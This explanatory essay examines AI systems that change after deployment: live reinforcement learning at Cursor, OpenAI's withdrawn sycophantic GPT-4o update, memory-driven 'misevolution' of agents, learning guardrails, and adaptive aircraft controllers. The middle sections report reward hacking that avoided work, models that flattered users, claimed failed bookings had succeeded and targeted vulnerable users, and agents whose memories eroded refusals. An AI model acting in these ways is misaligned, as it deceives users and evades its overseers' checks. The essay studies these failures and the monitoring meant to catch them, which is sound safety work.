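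The second habit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because a programmer with an ambiguous request may welcome a clarifying question. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it began to ask such questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. A reward of 0 for showing nothing had taught Tab to hold back, as the company wanted, but a similar way to avoid losing reward taught Composer to avoid work.

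Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users complain when their work doesn't get done. Raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want. Both habits arose because it did not, and it was the company's monitoring that revealed the second.

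Developers can catch cheating in simulations as well. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted piece of a program. The model worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. On another task, it decompiled a program to recover what it was supposed to write. Cursor found both tricks with AI monitoring tools. When the training happens in a simulation, no customer has to use the model while it is learning such tricks.

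A release check can also reward the wrong behavior. Cursor's tests for Composer 2 include one for over-eager editing, which uses questions that call for an answer and no change to the code. On its own, that test would give a good score to a model that had almost stopped editing, so the check also has to include requests where the right response is to edit the code.

### What happens to a customer's test

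Suppose a bank spends two weeks testing Composer before letting its programmers use it. With a release every five hours, the bank may test as many as 67 versions, and its programmers may then use a version that was not among them. The test results would be an average over versions that the bank cannot tell apart. If the trial took place while Composer was asking too many questions, the bank might conclude that the agent was cautious about changing code. Cursor's correction would then make that conclusion wrong, even though the correction improved Composer.

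Small losses can also add up even when every release passes its checks. If a model solves 60 percent of a 400-task benchmark, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so one run cannot distinguish a real loss of 0.2 points from noise. Thirty such losses would lower the score by 6 points, and with a release every five hours, they would accumulate in just over six days. A company that compared each version only with the one before could miss the decline. Cursor reduces the noise by repeating its tests, and comparing every version with a fixed older one would make the accumulated loss visible.

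When Cursor evaluates a model during training, it uses pinned (unchanging) versions of its editor and the software behind it, so that it can attribute a change in the results to the model. A bank that wants to repeat last month's test needs the model pinned as well. A supplier could provide this by keeping a dated version of the model available alongside the live one, but it would have to pay to run both, and the dated version would miss later corrections.

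If the bank knows the reward, it can predict some things about a model that keeps changing. Under Jain's simplified rule, it can expect Tab to move towards showing suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance, whatever the version. But the bank would have needed the real rule, including its quirks, to predict the unnecessary questions. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would make one bank's test results less useful to another.

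### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The checks can still fail when releases are further apart. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

This was periodic retraining rather than online learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates of this kind since launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024.

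User ratings still played a part, because the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post-mortem, described the mistake as too much attention to short-term feedback.

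Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. In an invented example, each answer's reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the user ratings. A candid answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. When the ratings have a weight of 30 percent, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.62. Two changes then each raise that weight by 10 percentage points. Either change alone leaves the candid answer just ahead, at 0.68 to 0.66, so testing them separately would not reveal a problem. Together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.70 to 0.65, and training then favours flattery.

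OpenAI had tested the combined model too. The offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

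Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could hardly have shown whether the testers were right, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped make the model sycophantic. A test of a system trained on user ratings needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on user approval.

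Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

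In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Only 2 percent gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. This would appear as a slight improvement in an A/B test based on average satisfaction, because the 2 percent liked the responses they got. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

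Adding safety training examples improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter out bad conversations, which helped somewhat more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users' backgrounds included deliberate hints that they were gullible, so gullible real users might be harder to identify. The experiment is better evidence that training on ratings can produce such behaviour than it is of how often this happens.

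OpenAI's rollback was fairly quick. The company began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday and monitored early use. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even these few days affected many people.

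OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not actively announce it. It later promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases. This is a form of staged release, in which a company gives a version to a small group first and expands access only if the results are acceptable.

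OpenAI could roll back because it had an earlier version and knew it was better. Restoring an old version of Composer would have stopped it from avoiding edits only temporarily, because the next updates would have trained the same habit back in until Cursor changed the reward.

### The case for never stopping

In June 2026 *Position* used Tab as an example to argue that deployed RL systems in general should keep learning. Many systems work in environments too complex for them to model fully, so training before release will never find the best behaviour. Some of these systems also keep receiving a usable reward after release, such as a programmer's acceptance of a suggestion. A system that doesn't learn from this reward performs worse than it could. The paper exempts some systems, such as a program that already plays checkers perfectly.

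The paper lists reasons why a deployed system's environment keeps changing. The system itself may change it, as when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes. Outside conditions such as seasons or markets may shift, the operators may want something new, and situations may arise that did not occur in training. These premises are well supported. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, assigns drivers to passengers, and each assignment moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft introduced online RL to make these assignments in 2021 and, according to *Position*, gained more than $30 million a year in revenue.

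It is less clear that a system has to learn continuously to get such benefits. The gains at Cursor and Lyft were improvements over an earlier system. They are evidence that learning from live data works, but they don't show how quickly the new system would have got worse if the company had then stopped updating it.

The paper's own experiment does compare continued learning with frozen versions. A controller has to swing a simulated pendulum upright while rust stiffens its joint. One version of the controller learns throughout 250,000 steps, and the other uses copies of its policy saved every 30,000 steps, with no updates in between. The saved copies eventually do as well as the learner when there is no rust, but they fall behind when there is, because they were trained when the joint was looser and have not learned to push hard enough.

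This result supports the claim that a fixed policy can fail when conditions change. But the reward in the experiment always measured the right thing, and no human user could distort it. The result also depends on how much the rust grows between copies, so more frequent retraining might close much of the gap.

The paper claims that fixed policies are no safer, since they degrade or need human intervention. The pendulum example shows degradation, but whether degradation is unsafe depends on the task. An outdated code suggestion is mostly a nuisance, while an outdated factory controller may injure somebody. The paper doesn't compare the risk of human intervention with the risk of unattended learning. In the GPT-4o case, people both approved the bad update and removed it, which gives some support to each side.

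The premise with the weakest support is that the reward is reliable. *Position* limits its argument to cases where this holds, and names acceptance rates and clicks as reliable feedback that many companies waste. But the reward failed at Cursor, at OpenAI and in the simulations of Williams and colleagues. Acceptance rates are easy to measure accurately but can still be a poor measure of code quality.

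Some premises of the case for a stable version are also stronger than others. By definition, tests of a locked model stay valid while its inputs remain similar, and OpenAI's rollback shows the value of having a known version to return to. But the case also assumes that testing before release will catch a bad version, and it failed to do so with GPT-4o. The accounts from Cursor don't measure how much frequent releases harm customers who rely on earlier tests. The bank's difficulty is an inference, and some customers may prefer the faster improvements.

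*Position* recommends monitoring systems as they learn and keeping a fallback policy in case one behaves unexpectedly. Before releasing its system worldwide, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the old policy and the new one and compare the results. This method suits a system whose decisions affect one another, because if the two policies served different passengers at the same time, each would change the supply of drivers available to the other.

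A company can also learn from users without letting their reactions change the weights directly. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described how ratings, comments and A/B tests help the company design new tests and harder training tasks for its next model. People can check whether users' complaints have a common cause before deciding what to reward. This is slower, but the company may notice a bad reward before a model has learned from it.

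Where live training is worth having, the reactions can come from people who don't need a stable product. Volunteers could use the version that changes every few hours, while other customers received a dated version every month or two after longer testing. Medical regulators have gone further for some devices by authorising certain updates in advance. Cursor's model would probably learn more slowly under this arrangement, because Jackson and colleagues need large batches of reactions to improve it, and a smaller group would take longer to supply them.

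## AI agents that change through memory while the model stays fixed

OpenAI undid the faulty GPT-4o update by restoring an earlier version of the model. That remedy would not work for an AI agent whose behaviour has changed through its memory, because its model is still the approved one. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Many agents store notes, past solutions, small programs they have written and corrections from users. The software around the model retrieves some of this material when a similar task comes up.

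### From a stored note to a changed decision

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the arrangement with a short formula:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new request, M is everything in memory, and M(x) is the few entries the software retrieves for x. The model π, with parameters θ, receives the request and these entries as one input and produces the response y. After each task, the software may add an entry to M. The response to the same request can therefore change even if θ stays fixed.

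The contents of M often depend on feedback. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions with good ratings and later retrieve those closest in meaning to the current task.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent of this kind. A language model playing the customer wrote a request. The agent received the request with a list of possible actions, each action's past success rate, and examples of earlier successes and failures. It chose an action, such as an explanation, an exchange or a refund, and wrote a reply. A simulated customer then rated the reply, and the software stored the rating.

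One rating can change what the agent does next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations have earned a high rating in 12 of 20 cases and refunds in 3 of 5, a success rate of 60 percent for each. A customer with no valid claim asks for a refund, the agent pays, and the customer gives it the top rating. The success rate of refunds rises to 4 in 6, or 67 percent, and the memory now includes an example of a groundless refund that was rated highly. The next customer only asks about the exchange policy, but the agent offers a refund because refunds have the highest success rate. If this customer also gives a high rating, the rate rises again.

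Something close to this happened in the simulation. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that small losses of safety can add up over many generations of an agent, as they could over Composer's releases. Comparing the agent with a fixed older version would eventually reveal such a gradual decline, but a monthly comparison might not catch a sudden change until weeks after a single bad refund.

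### The misevolution experiments

Shao and colleagues call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". They tested four ways an agent can change itself. One, retraining its own parameters, made all the models they tested less safe. The other three change the agent's memory, tools or workflow and leave its parameters alone.

The memory experiment used a coding agent running on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these strategies in its input. Without them, it refused all but one request (99.4 percent). With them, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter, it did not refuse, but its code was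 not good enough to count as a successful attack.

A second memory test covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 40 situations from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Before answering, each model received records of three past successes and three past failures. The models made unsafe choices in about 72 percent of cases on average with this memory, and in none without it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, apparently because reassurance had worked in the past.

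In the tool experiment, eight models worked through pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, the agent could reuse the tool where security mattered, for example on an archive containing a file path designed to reach outside its folder. On average, 65.5 percent of the runs were unsafe. Sometimes the tool was vulnerable, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool for removing personal details from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

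A program rearranged the workflow steps of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B to improve its coding scores. The agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow made three attempts and chose the best. This looked harmless, but the selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which could be the more harmful one when the request was malicious.

Simple fixes helped somewhat. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

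### How far the tests resemble real use

The 72 percent figure needs the most caution. The researchers wrote those memories by hand. In the customer-service version, they also named the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" in its instructions, defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and offered the success rates as a guide to its decisions. A model that chose the highest-rated action was arguably following instructions. The test shows that models will follow a misleading record, but not how often an agent would build one in ordinary use.

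The 100-round simulation is better on this point because the agent's own interactions produced the record. However, the same model played both customer and agent, and there were only ten test queries, so each one changes the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points. The coding experiment used realistic software problems, but the version with memory also had a much longer input and an added instruction to learn from earlier tasks, either of which might have weakened the refusals regardless of what the memories contained.

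Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility with other agents, which built up memories from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful tasks. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37 percent before it had any memories, 51 percent afterwards, and 38 percent when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The results for four other models were similar, so the content of the memories seems to be responsible for the increase.

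In the tests with a fixed memory, compliance with harmful requests rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, although in some cases by only about 2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the memories describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to decline them. Retrieving more entries made the problem worse. Adding memories of refusals reduced it, but the agent then did worse on harmless tasks because it refused too many of them.

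Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that Shao and colleagues compared overall rates and so could not attribute any particular failure to the agent's changes to itself. *SEABench* instead pairs each learning agent with a copy of the same model that doesn't learn. Both act as a personal assistant with access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The learning agent first works through five tasks with feedback and may revise its instructions, memory or tools as it does so. The researchers then switch learning off and give both agents five safety tests.

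The researchers used a search program to find safety tests that a learning agent would fail and its unchanging copy would pass. This partly explains why the learning agents failed 316 of the 720 selected tests and the copies failed none. Across every version of a test that the search tried, which is a fairer comparison, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the copies failed 833 (24 percent). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. Some of the changes may have made the agent safer, though chance will account for part of both numbers. In the selected tests, the learning agents completed 47 percent of the downstream tasks, compared with 36 percent for the copies.

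*MemEvoBench* (2026) reports results in the same direction. Attacks succeeded substantially less often when the model had to answer without its memory, and the risk persisted in a more realistic memory system called A-MEM. All of these experiments are good evidence that harmless-looking memories can weaken a model's caution, but because they used simulated tasks, we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens to companies' agents in ordinary use.

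### LiSA: learning that waits for evidence

The same mechanism can make a system safer. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) let a guardrail learn from reports of its mistakes while the underlying model stays fixed. They wanted it to learn local standards that a developer can't list in advance, such as what colleagues in a particular office may tell each other about a client.

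At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the reported mistakes into at most three new rules, called broad policies. One policy allowed people in confidential jobs to share public information such as event schedules. The software keeps count of the cases that support each policy and those that contradict it.

Broad policies can go wrong where similar cases have opposite answers. In one group of cases, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended an interfaith lecture, but not that he had attended a meeting of a fringe group. When the software finds similar cases with opposite answers, it writes local rules for both the acceptable and the unacceptable ones, listing the details that separated them.

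A confidence gate decides which broad policies the guardrail may use. For a policy with s supporting and c contradicting cases, the confidence is

Conf = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of the policy's true accuracy is given the counts, if all values seemed equally likely at the start. The true accuracy has a 95 percent probability of being above the distribution's 5th percentile. When no cases contradict the policy, this percentile is 0.05^(1/(s+1)), where s is the number of supporting cases. One supporting case gives 0.22, whereas simple accuracy would already be 100 percent. Four cases give 0.549 and five give 0.607. The default threshold is 0.55, so a policy needs five supporting cases, or about seven if one case contradicts it.

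If no broad policy passes the gate and no local rule fits, the original guardrail decides alone.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of privacy and safety decisions, with 50 or 60 cases a day for five to ten days. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed and false alarms into a score with a maximum of 1. The fixed guardrail scored 0.818, and LiSA scored 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20 percent of the reported labels at random, LiSA scored 0.917 with the gate and 0.854 without it. With correct labels, the gate made little difference to the average, and the local rules contributed more than the gate did.

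The gate's requirement of five supporting cases is less strict than it sounds, because a new policy's initial support is the number of that day's reports with the same correct answer, whatever they were about. Six mistaken refusals on unrelated matters would give every new "allow" policy a support of six, enough to pass the gate the next morning. Local rules don't go through the gate, and one false report beside one true report can be enough to create them.

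The simulation also gave the guardrail feedback on every mistake it made. Real users will probably complain when it blocks their work but may never find out that it let a secret through, which would make its rules more permissive. Random label errors are also milder than a group of users sending the same false report, which is closer to how spam filters are poisoned.

LiSA's learning is therefore only partly bounded. The model stays fixed, and each decision uses at most two broad policies and two local rules, all of which anybody can read. But no limit prevents the rules from permitting a particular action, and Kim and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. An operator who wants an operating envelope has to add one, such as a list of actions that the guardrail must refuse whatever its memory contains.

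### Why a version number no longer identifies the system

Suppose a retailer installs the same approved agent in two branches. After three months, one agent has stored records of a few well-rated refunds and the other has not. Both still have the same model name and version, and their model files are identical. Yet they give different answers to the same customer, and a test of one is weak evidence of how the other will behave.

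Both agents could still diverge if they were given the same training tasks. Das and colleagues point out that the same task may lead to different updates in different runs, or to no update. Small differences early in a task can grow as the agent continues. To identify such a system, an operator has to specify its model, instructions, memory, tools and retrieval settings at a stated time.

Change through memory is a problem for rules that apply to a model at release. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, a position paper, Arthur Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that such rules become less effective as more improvement comes from outside the model. Their category of "systems gain" covers tools, elaborate prompts and software that coordinates several steps or agents. A model's developer can't foresee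 all of these additions, which are cheap compared with training a model and spread freely when they succeed.

The paper concentrates on capabilities, but the memory experiments suggest that its argument also applies to whether an agent will use them. Memory didn't obviously give the coding agent in the misevolution study the ability to write malicious code, since its memories came from ordinary software repairs. The clearest change was in whether it refused. A developer could measure a model's abilities correctly before release and still be wrong about how readily a particular copy would use them six months later.

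Goemans and colleagues recommend adding oversight at other levels while keeping checks on the model. Where a company's system greatly increases what a model can do, they think that company is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. They also suggest limiting what agents may access and giving each agent a unique identifier. An identifier would distinguish the retailer's two agents, but an investigator would still need a record of what each had in memory on the day in question.

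Goemans and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve, so it remains the best place to intervene. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities, but weaker for refunds or privacy, where almost any competent model can do harm. The second is that too many companies build on these models to supervise them all. Goemans and colleagues accept that this is difficult, and doubt that frontier safety practices would be feasible or useful for most of these companies. The retailer would then mainly answer to existing consumer and data protection law, and would have to keep track of its agents' memories itself.

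### What an operator has to log, limit and reset

The log should record every change to memory, with its time, its source and any rating that prompted it. It should also record which entries the software retrieved for each decision. Shao and colleagues could explain the collapse at round 60 because they had such logs. An operator who knows which entries were retrieved can rerun a suspicious decision with one of them removed, repeating the test several times because the model's output may vary. Das and colleagues note that attributing a failure to a single stored item requires this kind of comparison, which they did not attempt.

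Reading an agent's stored notes is useful because text is much easier to understand than a change in millions of parameters. But it won't reveal every problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, for example, each memory was harmless on its own. An operator also has to test the agent with its current memory, and can run the same tests on a copy with an empty memory to see what the memory has changed.

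The deployment checklist by Shao and colleagues calls for a log that nobody can alter and for keeping as little personal data as possible. These aims conflict if the log contains whole customer conversations. One solution is to store the conversations separately, where the operator can delete them, and keep only references to them in the permanent log.

Limits on an agent are safest where the agent can't edit them. Das and colleagues found that new rules containing words like "always" often took priority over the safety instructions at the top of the agent's files. The retailer could instead program its payment system to require a person's approval for refunds above £50, which no stored note could change. It could also restrict a tool to the kind of data the agent wrote it for, scan new tools for security faults, and have the agent retrieve fewer memories at a time.

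Monitoring the model's written reasoning can catch some of what remains. A monitor built by Das and colleagues stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those that came from tools. A fault in a tool's code may not show up in the model's reasoning.

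To reset an agent, an operator needs dated snapshots of its instructions, memory and tools, at least one of which has passed a safety test. Deleting a single bad note may not be enough, because by the time anybody noticed the refund habit, the memory would probably contain several later refunds with high ratings, and perhaps a general strategy based on them. Restoring a snapshot from before the first bad refund removes all of these, along with everything useful the agent has learned since. As with Composer, the habit may return unless the retailer also changes the reward, which in this case is the customers' ratings.

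## Aircraft control systems that adapt in flight

Since the late 1950s, engineers have tested control systems that adapt in flight, because an aircraft's response to its controls changes with speed and height, and may change suddenly after damage. If a system adapts in the wrong way, the pilot may have only seconds to notice and must keep flying, whereas a retailer can switch off a faulty agent while looking for a good snapshot to restore.

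### How the X-15's controller set its own gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet. The air there is so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect, so the pilot steered with small rockets. During the descent the tail surfaces quickly became powerful again.

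One of the three X-15s had a controller called the MH-96 to cope with these changes. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, the pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, and the controller compared it with the actual rate. In simplified form,

tail movement = K × (desired rate − actual rate)

K is called the gain. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the pilot closely. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and causes another in the opposite direction, so the system oscillates.

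The best gain depends on how strongly the tail acts on the aircraft. If the system becomes unstable when the gain K times the tail's effectiveness exceeds some fixed value, then a tenfold rise in effectiveness during a descent cuts the highest safe gain to a tenth of what it was. The MH-96 found this limit by raising the gain until a slight, fast oscillation appeared, then adjusting the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. It therefore didn't need to measure airspeed, and its designers didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately.

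The MH-96 used adaptive control, not machine learning. It had no training data and changed only a few gains by a fixed rule. But it had the same kind of problem as the alarm threshold, because testing the aircraft at one gain did not show how it would behave at another, and misleading signals could make the system set the wrong gain.

In one respect the MH-96 made the aircraft more predictable for its pilot, because a given stick movement produced nearly the same rotation at any speed. It also removed some familiar cues. An aircraft's nose normally drops as it slows, for example, but the MH-96 held the nose steady. NASA reports that pilots generally liked the automatic corrections but felt somewhat uncomfortable without the cues.

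The gain was not at its ideal value most of the time, though the pilot usually didn't notice. Stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise could push it too low. It could also stay too high during a descent, because slack in the control linkages hid the small oscillation that should have lowered the gain.

On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The controller had commanded faster movement than the tail surfaces could deliver, and the large signals masked the small oscillation, so the gain rose even further. Pitch control was using all the available movement of these surfaces, which also controlled roll.

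The MH-96 always kept its gain between a fixed minimum and maximum, but these limits did not constrain the aircraft's behaviour the way the threshold limits constrained the alarm's. The maximum gain was suitable in very thin air but dangerous at lower altitudes. A permitted parameter range is only useful as an operating envelope if every value in it is safe in every condition the aircraft may meet.

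### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the aircraft on its 65th flight, which Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported that two malfunction lights had come on and continued the planned experiments.

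One of these required him to rock the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, he rocked them two or three times as far as he should have, and the nose began drifting to the right. At the peak of the flight, 266,000 feet, the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course. Within another half minute it was descending sideways. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, and the flight controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin.

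The aircraft came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down and diving steeply. NASA judged that it was still high enough for Adams to have a good chance of recovering. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The air was getting denser, so the gain needed to fall, but the oscillation prevented the MH-96 from lowering it. After 17 more seconds the aircraft began to break up under forces of more than 15 g, and Adams was killed.

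The accident board attributed the wrong heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and it blamed the MH-96 for the break-up. Barshi and his co-authors give much more weight to the electrical fault and to the people on the ground. Management had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment it considered non-critical. The ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction and could have ended the mission, and Adams would very likely have recovered if they had. The later analysis found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

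The attitude indicator had two modes, and Adams appears to have read the rarely used one as if it were the normal one. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also blame oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Adams apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control with another stick. Orr and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

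*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. We can't judge how dangerous adaptation is in general from a single accident with so many causes, but this one shows that knowing about a fault may not be enough to prevent an accident. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but nobody had foreseen this flight's combination of an arcing motor, a confusing display and a spin.

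Interest in adaptive control continued after the accident. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes how hard lessons about the trade-off between performance and stability led researchers to concentrate on controllers designed to be stable. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket used ideas from the X-15.

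### A neural network in an F-15

In 2006 NASA switched on a neural network in a modified F-15 fighter and let it learn in flight, as *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* records. NASA hoped an adaptive system could better handle extreme changes caused by failure or damage, according to *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

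The network was part of a larger controller, which *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* outlines. A reference model first converted the pilot's command into a desired motion. The controller then used a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from that motion to the necessary movements of the control surfaces, a method called dynamic inversion. If a surface jams, the mathematical model is wrong, and the aircraft does not move as intended. The network learned to add a correction. Simplified, this was

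correction = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a signal, such as the pilot's command, and each w is a weight. While the error persists, the learning rule changes each weight in the direction that should reduce the error, by an amount proportional to the error times that weight's signal. This doesn't require information about which part has failed.

Engineers simulated two kinds of failure. In one, they altered the feedback to the canards, small surfaces in front of the wings, to make the aircraft less stable. In the other, they froze one side of the stabilator, the movable horizontal tail. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force, along with an unwanted roll.

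Bosworth, summarising the tests for NASA, reported that the system generally behaved as predicted. The weights moved in the right direction, and turbulence and noisy measurements did not harm the learning. The safety system disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs. But the first simulated failure was milder than planned, because the real aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted. The test therefore provided less evidence about severe instability than intended.

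With the frozen stabilator, adaptation made the aircraft harder to fly. Without adaptation, pilots rated the aircraft 4 on average for precise formation flying, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In this phase of the tests, ratings for such failures got worse when the network was adapting. Bosworth reports a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft swinging, and attributes it to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's.

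In a simplified example of how this could happen, the damaged aircraft pitches half as much as expected, so the pilot learns to move the stick twice as far. Meanwhile, the network learns to double the aircraft's response. The pilot's next correction produces twice the intended motion, and the pilot has to reverse it, which gives the network a new error to learn from. Each adaptation is a sensible response to the original failure, but together they overcorrect. A simulation in which the pilot never changes technique would not reveal the problem.

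NASA responded by working on an improved network. The pilots had disliked the aircraft even though the weights had moved in the right direction, which is a problem for anyone who wants to approve a learning system by examining its learning rule.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

Disengaging the F-15's network when something went wrong is a simple form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October 2026, explains how to build runtime assurance around a much more complicated learning component using an established design called Simplex.

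The learning controller proposes an action. A monitor checks the state of the aircraft and the proposed action against stated limits, and normally lets the action through. If the action alone is the problem, a shield may reject or modify it. If the learning controller can no longer be trusted to stay within the limits, a switch gives control to a fallback controller. Engineers keep the fallback simple so that they can verify it, and it may do very little, such as hover or abort a landing.

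The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose an aircraft must never sink below 1,000 metres. It is descending at v metres per second when the monitor intervenes. The fallback needs half a second to take over, during which the descent rate stays the same, and then reduces that rate by 10 metres per second every second. Before the descent stops, the aircraft loses

0.5v + v²/20 metres

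At 50 metres per second this is 150 metres, so the monitor must switch at 1,150 metres or higher. At 100 metres per second it is 550 metres. A fixed warning height would therefore be too low for fast descents or needlessly high for slow ones. The monitor also needs a margin for what the learning controller might do before the next check. For more complicated motion, software can calculate the range of states the aircraft could reach in the next few seconds and switch if any are unsafe.

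If the measurements and assumptions are right, the aircraft stays above 1,000 metres whatever the learning controller has learned. Nobody has to predict the controller's next action or understand its weights. But the guarantee covers only the minimum altitude. Two versions of the controller may fly quite differently above 1,150 metres, and one may waste fuel or make the passengers ill. A badly trained version might trigger the fallback so often that the aircraft never completes its journey. Operators need other tests to predict this behaviour.

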